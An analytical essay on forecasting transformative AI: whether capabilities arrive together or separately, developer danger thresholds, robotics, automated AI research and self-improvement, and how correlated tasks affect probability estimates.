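In the conversations, Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know what two tasks have in common will underestimate how closely they are related. Ngo answered that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, since people who don't know how human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any thinking being could both see and hear. So a forecaster who doesn't understand two abilities can't tell from that alone whether they are more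 or less closely related than they seem.

Ngo also argued that the ability to act on the world comes in degrees. He imagined an agent trained on scientific experiments that last hours or days. It might be brilliant at finding patterns in the results but forget what it was doing if it ran for a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky pointed to Transformer-XL, a language model that trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens and could then handle about 4,000. That tenfold extension didn't surprise Ngo, though a hundredfold one would have surprised him a little.

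METR's time horizons have since doubled repeatedly, from minutes to hours, which looks more like Ngo's gradual scale than a sudden arrival of general planning. But developers were training models on longer tasks throughout this period, so the trend doesn't show how far a model's abilities extend beyond its training tasks.

Yudkowsky's main example of a general ability was the human mind, but Ngo attributed human success to bigger brains, small changes in motivation and attention that make infants imitate others and focus on language, and a rich culture to learn from. He doubted that our brains acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking, because they are so similar to chimpanzee brains and the two species separated so recently. On his account, chimpanzees already have fairly general intelligence but don't direct it at skills such as science.

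He drew some testable predictions from this. Chimpanzees with our adaptations for learning from others, raised in an equally rich culture, could do many manual jobs. A species no more intelligent than chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival, would be better at science than we are. And an AI trained only to answer questions, even one that answers them as well as a person does, would have almost as much trouble learning a range of real-world tasks as chimpanzees have learning science.

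Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, doubted the last prediction. She commented that predicting the world and influencing it may have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. Later events seem closer to her view, because developers have turned models trained mainly on text into agents that write software and operate computers. However, the prediction was about an AI without specific training for those tasks, and developers trained their models extensively on them. METR also found a large gap between models' time horizons on software tasks and on operating a screen, which suggests that turning text models into agents took additional work.

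Ngo also argued from evolution that human brains have been selected very little for doing science and a great deal for competing with other people, so building an AI as good at science as Einstein should be easier than building one equally good at gaining power. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that anyone who didn't understand what the two abilities share would overestimate how far scientific ability could advance without the other.

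### Small innovations and separate services

Hanson had argued with Yudkowsky about similar issues in 2008. He expects AI to advance through many small improvements because most innovation in other fields has happened that way, with only an occasional bigger advance, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. His 2008 essay *I Heart CYC* also emphasised knowledge over design. It praised a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand, and suggested that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If competence depends mostly on knowledge of a particular field, a system that is competent in one field won't automatically be competent in another.

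GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, was a problem for this view. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson had expected developers to need separate training for many fields, but GPT-3 generalised more widely, and from a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued it would. In a later conversation, Yudkowsky also admitted that he had concentrated on self-improving AI and overlooked the possibility that Hanson's case might fail sooner, for the more boring reason that much more computation was enough to bring rapid progress.

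Hanson was still partly right about knowledge. Language models contain an enormous amount of it, and when O'Brien and colleagues removed a subject from the training text, the models lost knowledge of that subject and little else. But he seems to have underestimated how many fields a single training run could cover.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson distinguishes whether innovations come in large lumps from whether tasks do. Many small improvements could add up to one system that does everything, and a single discovery could lead to many separate tools. AlphaZero, which has a separate network for each game, is close to the second case. So neither steady progress nor a breakthrough is evidence of whether capabilities are separate.

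Hanson drew this distinction in response to Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler argues that AI as a whole could become general without any general agent. Developers would offer many services, each performing some task, and one of these services would develop new ones. If it could quickly supply whatever was missing, the collection could do everything, although no single service could. Drexler expects that by the time anyone builds powerful self-modifying agents, the world will probably already have superhuman services of every kind.

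He thinks translation, for example, could become superhuman and remain safe. He accepts, as Bar-Hillel did, that wide knowledge of the world improves translation, but he argues that a system can have such knowledge and still do nothing except translate. If so, translation software could use much of the same knowledge as other tasks require without becoming a general agent.

Drexler also thought that the best way to build broad capabilities was to combine narrower ones. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after months of conversations with Drexler, Ngo called Drexler's ideas important but was sceptical about many of the conclusions. Developers have since mostly worked in the other direction, training a broad model and then adapting it to particular products. Google Translate still looks like a separate service, but it runs on Gemini, which also does many other things.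 An improvement to a shared model can reach all the services that use it in the same month, so their arrival dates are less independent than a list of separate products would suggest.

### Four expected orders

| | What should come first | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Perhaps theorem proving; then world-changing engineering and the ability to manipulate people, close together | Years of superhuman engineering by systems that remain poor at other kinds of planning |
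| Ngo | Superhuman mathematics, programming and much of science, well before the ability to pursue large goals over long periods | Systems trained only on short tasks that turn out to plan well over months |
| Hanson | Each field at its own pace, as knowledge accumulates | One advance that greatly improves many unrelated fields at once |
| Drexler | Whatever services developers choose to build, with general superhuman agents late | General agents that do most jobs better than combinations of specialised services |

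An AI that settled a famous conjecture would not help decide between Yudkowsky and Ngo, since both think this could happen early. Original science and engineering are more informative, but even in those fields, a gap of a year or two between capabilities would be compatible with Yudkowsky's view. He guessed, without confidence, that less than five years would separate roughly human-level AI from AI that could destroy the world if its developers gave it more computation.

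He also warned that technologies may not reach the market in the order they become possible. He said he wouldn't be surprised if AI ended the world before self-driving cars went on general sale, because a company able to build such a car would still face many questions about putting it on the road. The four views should therefore be compared with what systems can do in tests, not with what people can buy.

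### Danger thresholds as a test

AI developers test new models for a few capabilities that could cause severe harm, and announce when a model reaches a level they defined beforehand. These announcements show roughly when models gained several capabilities that could be very important.

| Date | Model | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | "High" in biology and chemistry |
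| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | "High" in cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | "Critical" in cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | First chemical and biological level reached, but not the second; no sustained doubling of the speed of AI research |

At OpenAI, cybersecurity reached "High" about seven months after biology did, and "Critical" about seven months later. The first gap might suggest that the two fields need different abilities, since a single core ability might be expected to bring both to "High" at the same time.

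But this doesn't follow. Suppose there is only one ability, which rises by one point a month, and the three thresholds lie at 10, 17 and 24 points. OpenAI would have reached them seven months apart. The dates would look the same if biology and cybersecurity had nothing in common and OpenAI had worked on one before the other. To tell these cases apart, we would need a common scale for the difficulty of each threshold, which nobody has.

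The definitions suggest that thresholds with the same name aren't equally difficult. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, even though they still have to do the physical work. In cybersecurity, a model can reach "High" by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. If OpenAI had defined "High" in cybersecurity as meaningful help for a beginner, a model would probably have reached it earlier, and the gap between the fields would have been smaller or even reversed.

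The dates also depend on how cautious the developer is. OpenAI applied both "High" labels as a precaution, without firm proof that the models had reached those levels. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra, and in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) it named Astra as its first model at that level. A developer also needs a new model to test before it can announce that a threshold has been reached, which can shift a date by months.

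Because Anthropic's results describe a single model, differences between models can't explain why Opus 5.5 reached one threshold and missed others. Anthropic's first chemical and biological threshold concerns known weapons, and its second concerns new ones. The model may have the relevant knowledge but not enough ability to do original work, or both thresholds may lie on a single scale of ability and the model fell just short of the higher one. Results reported only as "reached" or "not reached" fit both explanations. They also don't show whether Opus 5.5 missed the threshold of doubling research speed by a little or a lot.

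A model can reach a developer's highest threshold in one dangerous field without immediately reaching it in all the others. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity alone. This fits Ngo's view fairly well, since he expected programming to be among the early successes and cybersecurity depends heavily on it. But it is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because his standard was the design of molecular machines and he allowed for a gap of some years.

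Fast feedback is another reason for cybersecurity to come early, and it has little to do with core abilities. A program can check within minutes whether an attack on a test system worked, so developers can use reinforcement learning on a huge number of attempts, while a biology experiment may take weeks. Even if both fields required the same planning ability, models would get more practice in cybersecurity.

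Developers could run a much better test by training a model further on cybersecurity alone and measuring its progress in biological research design, using tasks in both fields that take experts equally long. A large gain in biology would suggest a shared ability, whatever the official thresholds were.

### Physical work

Physical work is the transformative capability least likely to follow from the others. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He attributed this to evolution, since animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Picking up a cup is a hard task that feels easy because the brain has excellent machinery for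 it.

Yudkowsky's own evidence supports the same conclusion. He reasoned that people have no part of the brain for designing cars, so they must design them with something more general. But large parts of the brain are for seeing and controlling movement. By the same reasoning, those skills may need something that a general planner doesn't provide.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) turns Moravec's observation into a forecasting method. He argues that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do a little, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. For example, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table in 2016 of what AI could do, and it doesn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions. For tasks AI can't yet do, Erdil recommends estimating their intrinsic difficulty, with the human brain as proof that a solution exists.

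He lists four things that together should be enough to build a network that can do any mental task a person can:

- about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second to run it, roughly what the brain performs
- about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train it, which is the brain's total over 30 years
- as much training data as a person sees in a lifetime
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which must be small enough to fit in the human genome

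Erdil writes that developers already have the first three for most tasks, so they lack only the algorithm. Evolution can't have used more than about 10<sup>45</sup> operations to find it, and developers have so far used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> in total. Erdil assumes that the total they will need is equally likely to fall at any of the 15 to 19 powers of ten in between. He expects developers' total to grow by three powers of ten by 2030, so the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3/19 to 3/15, or about 16% to 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The estimate is very rough, since there is little support for the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely.

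Erdil's conclusion about which abilities AI will match first doesn't depend on that percentage. He expects AI to match people first where it has more data than they do and where evolution gave them no special advantage, and to match them at seeing and moving later. He thinks scientific skill makes a job more exposed to automation by language models, because evolution had little reason to make people efficient at science. Economists had treated that skill as a sign that a job would resist such automation. Ngo also inferred from evolution that AI would become good at science early, though he meant earlier than at pursuing power.

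Progress in robotics so far mostly agrees with this order. By METR's estimates, Tesla's driving software has improved much more slowly than AI's performance in programming and mathematics. Robots can nevertheless do useful work. By early 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in American cities. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, reported in late 2025 that its machines had helped build more than 30,000 cars at a BMW factory by loading sheet-metal parts for welding, a single repeated movement in a fixed place. 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid at about the same time, and planned to have its staff guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

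General models help robots. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. The robot's model was built on one trained on images and text, and the web data helped most with unfamiliar kinds of object. A language model can learn from text that a plate goes in the sink, but learning how to grip a wet plate takes data from robots. Physical work thus seems to require some of the same abilities as other tasks without reducing to any of them.

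Robot data is scarce because somebody has to operate a machine to collect it, so Erdil's claim that developers have a human lifetime's worth of data is least convincing for physical skills. Developers may be able to make up for the shortage with simulation or by pooling data from many robots. Erdil's warning about extrapolation also applies here, so the clumsiness of household robots in 2026 is poor evidence about what they will be able to do in 2036.

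Some transformative capabilities don't require robots. A system that designs experiments can send written instructions to laboratory technicians, who must be paid and can only work at human speed. This arrangement could change chemistry and biology a great deal. But without robots, the system can't replace the technicians, or builders, nurses and cooks. Robotics therefore affects when machines can do most human work much more than it affects when they can lead scientific research.

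## Would a system that can do AI research give us the other capabilities?

An AI system that can't load a dishwasher might still be able to develop one that can. If machines could do the work of AI researchers, every other task would reduce indirectly to AI research. One would solve task T by asking the automated researcher to build a system that does T, then running that system. Yampolskiy's proof that programming is AI-hard works the same way, since his programming oracle writes the program that answers the judge.

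Many direct reductions fail because the converter would have to include a research team. The indirect route avoids this problem because the oracle does the research and the converter only describes the task. But real research takes chips, data and time, while an imagined oracle answers instantly and needs none of these. If the research still uses nearly as much of them as before, the reduction is of little use to a forecaster.

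### From Good's argument to PASTA

The idea dates back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else.

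His premise is stronger than it needs to be. A machine that surpasses everyone at everything already has the other capabilities, without building anything. The argument is more useful to a forecaster if the machine is good only at research, because the other capabilities then have to come from what it builds.

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a large charitable funder, started from a weaker premise in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). He described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" (PASTA), AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA need not be a general intelligence, or even a single system. Some systems might write papers, others might check them for errors or originality, and "manager" systems might assign the work. Karnofsky expected explosive progress because the number of human minds limits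 how fast new ideas appear, whereas PASTA could copy itself and generate ideas, including ideas for building better versions of itself.

Two months later, Karnofsky described the weakest point of his argument in *Weak point in "most important century"*. AI might automate 99% of the work and still speed up progress much less than he had claimed. It might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but not get clearance from regulators. Even with everything automated, it might have to wait for results from the real world. He thought automating a few activities could be enough, such as making computers, solar panels and manufacturing robots, because each helps to produce more of the others. He conceded that he hadn't worked out how to automate each one.

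How much the last 1% matters depends on how long it takes. If it accounts for 1% of the time, progress could still become up to 100 times as fast, but if it accounts for half, progress can become at most twice as fast, however quickly machines do the rest.

### What automated labour leaves to pay

Measured in calendar time, the conversion cost of a task is roughly

*t* = *t*<sub>labour</sub> + *t*<sub>computation</sub> + *t*<sub>data</sub> + *t*<sub>world</sub>.

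Labour is the time people or machines spend having ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Computation is the time experiments and training runs take on the available chips, and data is the time needed to collect examples or measurements. The last term is time in the physical world, such as the months it takes to build a machine or see whether patients recover.

The table applies this to three targets: a new software skill, such as programming in an unfamiliar language; a household robot that can clean a kitchen; and a drug that needs clinical trials. The numbers are invented, and in real projects these stages overlap.

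| Months spent on | Software skill | Household robot | New drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Computation | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Data | 1 | 24 | 9 |
| Physical world | 0 | 18 | 84 |
| Total | 9 | 72 | 120 |
| Total if labour is ten times as fast | 3.6 | 50.4 | 98.4 |

If labour were ten times as fast, we would get the software skill 2.5 times as fast, but the robot only 1.4 times as fast and the drug only 1.2 times as fast. Speeding up labour further would barely help with the drug, because the other three terms add up to eight years.

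Better research can also shrink the other terms. An automated researcher could write its own practice problems for the software skill, along with programs that check the answers, which would leave computation as the main requirement. Better simulation or learning methods might reduce the amount of recorded movement the robot needs, but somebody would still have to build robots, put them in kitchens and find out how they fail. A company could shorten this stage by testing a thousand robots at once, if it could pay for them.

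About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so a system that chose better candidates could save years of wasted trials. But a trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years takes at least five years. Each new drug also needs its own trials, whereas a company that has trained a network to clean kitchens can copy the network to every robot it makes.

Researchers in some fields have already collected the necessary data, as biologists had before AlphaFold. In other fields, an automated researcher might have to wait for the measurements.

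By this breakdown, AI research is one of the easier kinds of research to automate, because it happens on computers and a program can score many of its results. But when one kind of work speeds up, the next slowest step limits progress. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

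### How much of AI research do machines do?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

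Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. The company used its own models to rate the work, and it acknowledges the risk of having AI judge what AI has done. Outsiders have no standard method for comparing the figure with another company's.

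The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If it were a share of working time, and that work took no time at all, research overall would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come partly from the work in which Claude only collaborates.

OpenAI made a similar claim in the same month. In *Research acceleration*, it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it and setting the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

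The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the reason, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

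Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the speed-up may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. The indirect reduction should also work first on these tasks.

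Even so, the estimate suggests that the situation is changing quickly, since Opus 5.5 missed Anthropic's doubling threshold in September. In a review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed an earlier warning threshold for automated research.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

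software progress ∝ (labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research computation)<sup>0.45</sup>.

Research ideas and the chips needed to test them are of little use without each other, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. If it does, some of the extra progress comes from the added chips. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's finding doesn't settle whether he is right, because it concerns computation for training and his argument concerns computation for research.

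The formula also gives a rough check on employees' reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive. With computation fixed, 12 times the labour would make software progress almost four times as fast (12<sup>0.55</sup>). METR measured about half of that, though for overall capability rather than software alone. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or the rest of the company may not be able to keep up.

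### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Benchmarks and company records provide little evidence about whether AI can choose a research question and recognise a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using the research questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a tabular model was built for.

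They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, web access, chips for experiments and $3,000 for calls to the model. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. It didn't see the original paper and couldn't look up the answer, because the original was unpublished. An author of each original paper, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the result.

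The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Humans only fixed a bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

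The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They started with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own, and dropped them after small, weak tests. The one studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

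AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the study. This is relevant to Karnofsky's proposal to train AI judges and use them to train AI researchers. If the judges can recognise good research, developers could use reinforcement learning to improve the researchers quickly. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the AI reviewers may reject everything.

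Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the failures, so a quirk of one model is a less likely explanation. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the result is better evidence about which part of research is hard for AI than about what the newest systems can do.

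It is also compatible with METR's finding. Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, who could still supply the judgement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much of AI development consists of improving a known score rather than answering open-ended questions. If most of it does, AI research could become largely automatic while agents still write bad papers. But the resulting researcher would be a weaker oracle, because it could build solvers for tasks that come with a score, while people would have to work out how to measure success at the others.

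### Can the improvement sustain itself?

Good's argument requires a series of improvements, and each may be harder to find than the last. Kirgis and colleagues name Cunningham and colleagues (2026) among the forecasters who link explosive progress to AI systems doing AI research. Progress would become explosive only if better AI sped up research more than the growing difficulty slowed it down.

Greenblatt's formula puts numbers on the condition. Suppose AI does all the research labour and the company has a fixed stock of chips. Each time its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and research goes 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the next doubling of efficiency requires 1.3 times as much research as the last, it takes 1.3/1.46, or 89%, as long. The doublings then keep speeding up until something outside the formula stops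 them. If the next doubling requires 1.6 times as much research, it takes 109% as long, and progress slows.

The threshold is therefore 1.46 with fixed chips, and would be 2 if computation for experiments doubled along with labour. A forecast depends on how fast the difficulty grows and how well labour can substitute for chips, both of which are uncertain. The formula may understate the effect of a chip shortage, since it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage. If every idea needs a large experiment, additional researchers will mostly wait for chips.

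METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is evidence for a self-sustaining process, but METR's staff said their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more, and Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. People also still do much of the work, so doubling AI labour doesn't yet double total labour.

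### From an automated coder to everything else

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, treats automated AI research as the route to the other capabilities. Its forecasting model has a series of milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all the programmers at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace all its human researchers as well |
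| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match the best human experts at virtually every mental task |
| Artificial superintelligence | Surpass the best humans by a wide margin at virtually every mental task |

The group estimates when the automated coder will arrive largely by extrapolating METR's time horizons. It then models how much faster research becomes once coding is automated, and how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose informative experiments and learn from them. It derives the dates of the later milestones from this model. The forecast has no separate trend for law, medicine or management, so the dates for all three depend heavily on a trend measured mostly on software tasks.

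The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence for the model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) places a doubling of pace several months earlier than the *AI 2027* timeline does. It adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The case studies by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an automated coder might not lead to an automated researcher. Their agents came close to being automated coders on these two projects but showed poor research taste. Being able to complete longer programming tasks would not necessarily improve their taste, because the person who writes such a task has already decided what counts as success. The AI Futures Project models taste separately, so the disagreement is about how soon taste will follow coding ability. Tadepalli's argument suggests another possible obstacle, since a company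 with an automated coder may not have enough chips to run the experiments it proposes.

The indirect reduction is the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an expert at virtually every mental task, and its main obstacle is data. An AI company has records of its own code, experiments and results. It has far fewer records of how a good negotiator judges the mood in a room or how an experienced nurse notices that a patient is getting worse. A better learning algorithm might need very few examples, as people do. Otherwise, the automated researcher would have to wait for someone to collect more examples, or for its systems to learn on the job, which they could do only as fast as the work itself happens.

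Even the last milestone covers only mental tasks. A superhuman AI researcher might deliver the new software skill within weeks and a design for the household robot soon after, but a factory would still have to build the robot. A drug it proposed on its first day would need the same years of trials as any other.

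## How should a forecast count tasks that are not independent?

An automated researcher might make the software skill, the household robot and the new drug all arrive sooner, so their dates are not independent even though each needs something the others don't. Many forecasts of transformative AI turn a list like this, of tasks that machines must master or conditions that must hold, into a single probability. That probability can change more than twentyfold depending on how the forecaster thinks the items are related, even if the probability of each item stays the same.

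### Ten tasks and one date

Suppose a forecaster gives machines a 70% chance of mastering each of ten tasks by a certain date. If the tasks are independent, the chance that machines master all ten is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. If machines will master either all ten or none, as they would if a solver for any one task could immediately be converted into solvers for the rest, the chance is 70%.

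A common way to model the cases in between is to give each task *i* a score

*X*<sub>i</sub> = √ρ *M* + √(1 − ρ) ε<sub>i</sub>.

*M* is a factor that all the tasks share, such as the overall pace of AI research, and ε<sub>i</sub> is the luck specific to task *i*. *M* and the ε<sub>i</sub> are independent standard normal variables, and ρ is the correlation between any two tasks' scores. Machines master a task by the date if its score is above −0.524, which has a 70% probability.

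For any fixed value *m* of the shared factor, the tasks are independent, and each has a probability of

Φ((0.524 + √ρ *m*) / √(1 − ρ)),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. If ρ is 0.5, this simplifies to Φ(0.742 + *m*).

| Shared factor | Chance for each task | Chance for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 40% | 0.01% |
| Average | 77% | 7% |
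| One standard deviation above average | 96% | 66% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 99.7% | 97% |

To get the overall chance, we average the last column over every possible value of *m*, weighting each by its normal density φ(*m*):

*P*(all ten) = ∫ Φ(0.742 + *m*)<sup>10</sup> φ(*m*) d*m* ≈ 0.25.

Nearly all of this 25% comes from futures in which research in general goes better than average. Four independent tasks at 70% each would give about the same probability (0.7<sup>4</sup> is 24%), so the ten tasks here count as roughly four independent ones.

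The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. METR's 0.73 can't replace it, because it measures how alike different models' performance is across tasks, not how arrival dates correlate.

The same problem affects forecasts of waiting times. Suppose the wait for each of the ten tasks averages ten years and is exponential, which means that the chance of success in the next year stays the same however long the wait has already lasted. With ten independent tasks open, the first success comes after one year on average. Nine tasks then remain, so the next success takes another 10/9 years, and so on until the last task, which takes ten years by itself. The expected time until machines master all ten is

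10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29 years.

If all ten arrive together, the expected time is ten years. For a case in between, suppose all ten tasks first need the same new method, which takes five years on average, and then each needs work of its own, which takes another five on average. Each task still takes ten years on average, and the correlation between any two waits is 0.5. The expected time for all ten is 5 + 5 × 2.93, or about 20 years.

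### Dependence can also lower a forecast

Some outcomes need only one success. For example, any one of ten inventions might be enough to transform society, and each might have a 10% chance of arriving by the forecast date. The probability that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, if the inventions are independent, but only 10% if either all of them arrive or none do.

| Outcome | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Fully dependent |
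|---|---|---|---|
| All ten succeed (70% each) | 3% | 25% | 70% |
| At least seven succeed (70% each) | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| At least one succeeds (10% each) | 65% | 40% | 10% |

The middle row hardly changes. If machines have a 70% chance of mastering each of ten tasks, they master seven on average however the tasks are related. Dependence only makes very high and very low totals more common. A forecaster therefore needs to decide how many of the tasks the outcome requires before considering correlations. If it requires only most of them, the correlations may matter very little.

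No single task count is right for every purpose. In the table, ten tasks with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about four independent tasks in the top row and about five in the bottom row.

Tasks can also compete for funding. If developers had enough money for exactly seven of the ten and chose them at random, each task would still have a 70% chance of being achieved, but the chance of achieving all ten would be zero. So independence isn't the most pessimistic assumption. Something like this could happen if investors cut funding in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where developers pay for each ability separately.

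### What a solved task is worth as evidence

In the model with a correlation of 0.5, learning that machines have mastered one task raises the probability for any other task from 70% to 80%. A second success raises it to 84% and a third to 87%. After nine successes, the probability for the tenth task is 94%. Each success adds less than the one before because it is mostly further evidence about the same shared factor.

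Forecasters who count related successes as separate evidence can become far too confident. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that general AI will arrive within ten years, and that success on a certain kind of test is twice as likely if it will as if it won't. Five independent successes would raise the odds to 32 to 1 (2<sup>5</sup>), a probability of 97%. If one improvement to a language model produced all five, the odds would be only 2 to 1, or 67%. When a new model sets records on a dozen tests in the same week, the second estimate is usually closer to the truth.

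### A chain of ten events

In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, published a well-known forecast of this kind. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all human work for $25 an hour or less. They listed ten events that they thought had to happen:

| Event by 2043 | Probability, given the events above it |
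|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running them costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent the outcome | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't prevent it | 90% |
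| Wars don't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for correlation between the events by multiplying "cascading conditional probabilities", so each figure assumes that the earlier events have happened. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, is much higher than it would have been without that assumption, because companies would build more factories in a world that was clearly close to such AI. If all ten conditional probabilities are right, the product is right too, however strongly the events are correlated. Adjusting it upwards for correlation would count the dependence twice.

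A critic therefore has to argue that some of the probabilities are wrong or that the outcome doesn't require all ten events. One commenter argued that better algorithms could make up for expensive chips, so AI could arrive even if progress on one of them was disappointing. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above average by requiring each quantity to be above average. That gives 1/32, or about 3%, when the right answer is 50%. The forecasters replied that they had considered a wide range of computing needs before settling on a figure. This answers part of the objection, but "someone invents the algorithms" is still hard to define without stating how much computation the algorithms may use.

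Another dispute concerned the last five events. Their probabilities multiply to 38%, which leaves a 62% chance that something such as a war or regulation prevents the outcome. A reader pointed out that the first five events together have a chance of only about 1%, so if they do happen by 2043, they will probably happen just before it. Little time would then remain for anything to go wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drew the opposite conclusion, because even a short delay would make a project with no time to spare miss its deadline. Their reasoning works if the first five figures are estimates for a world without disruptions, but if those figures already allow for some wars and recessions, the last five count the same risks again.

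The largest disagreement was about how much AI would speed up its own development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that if this happened quickly, their probabilities would look "too low and too independent". Automated research could help with algorithms, running costs and robots, so someone who saw it succeed should raise their estimates for all three.

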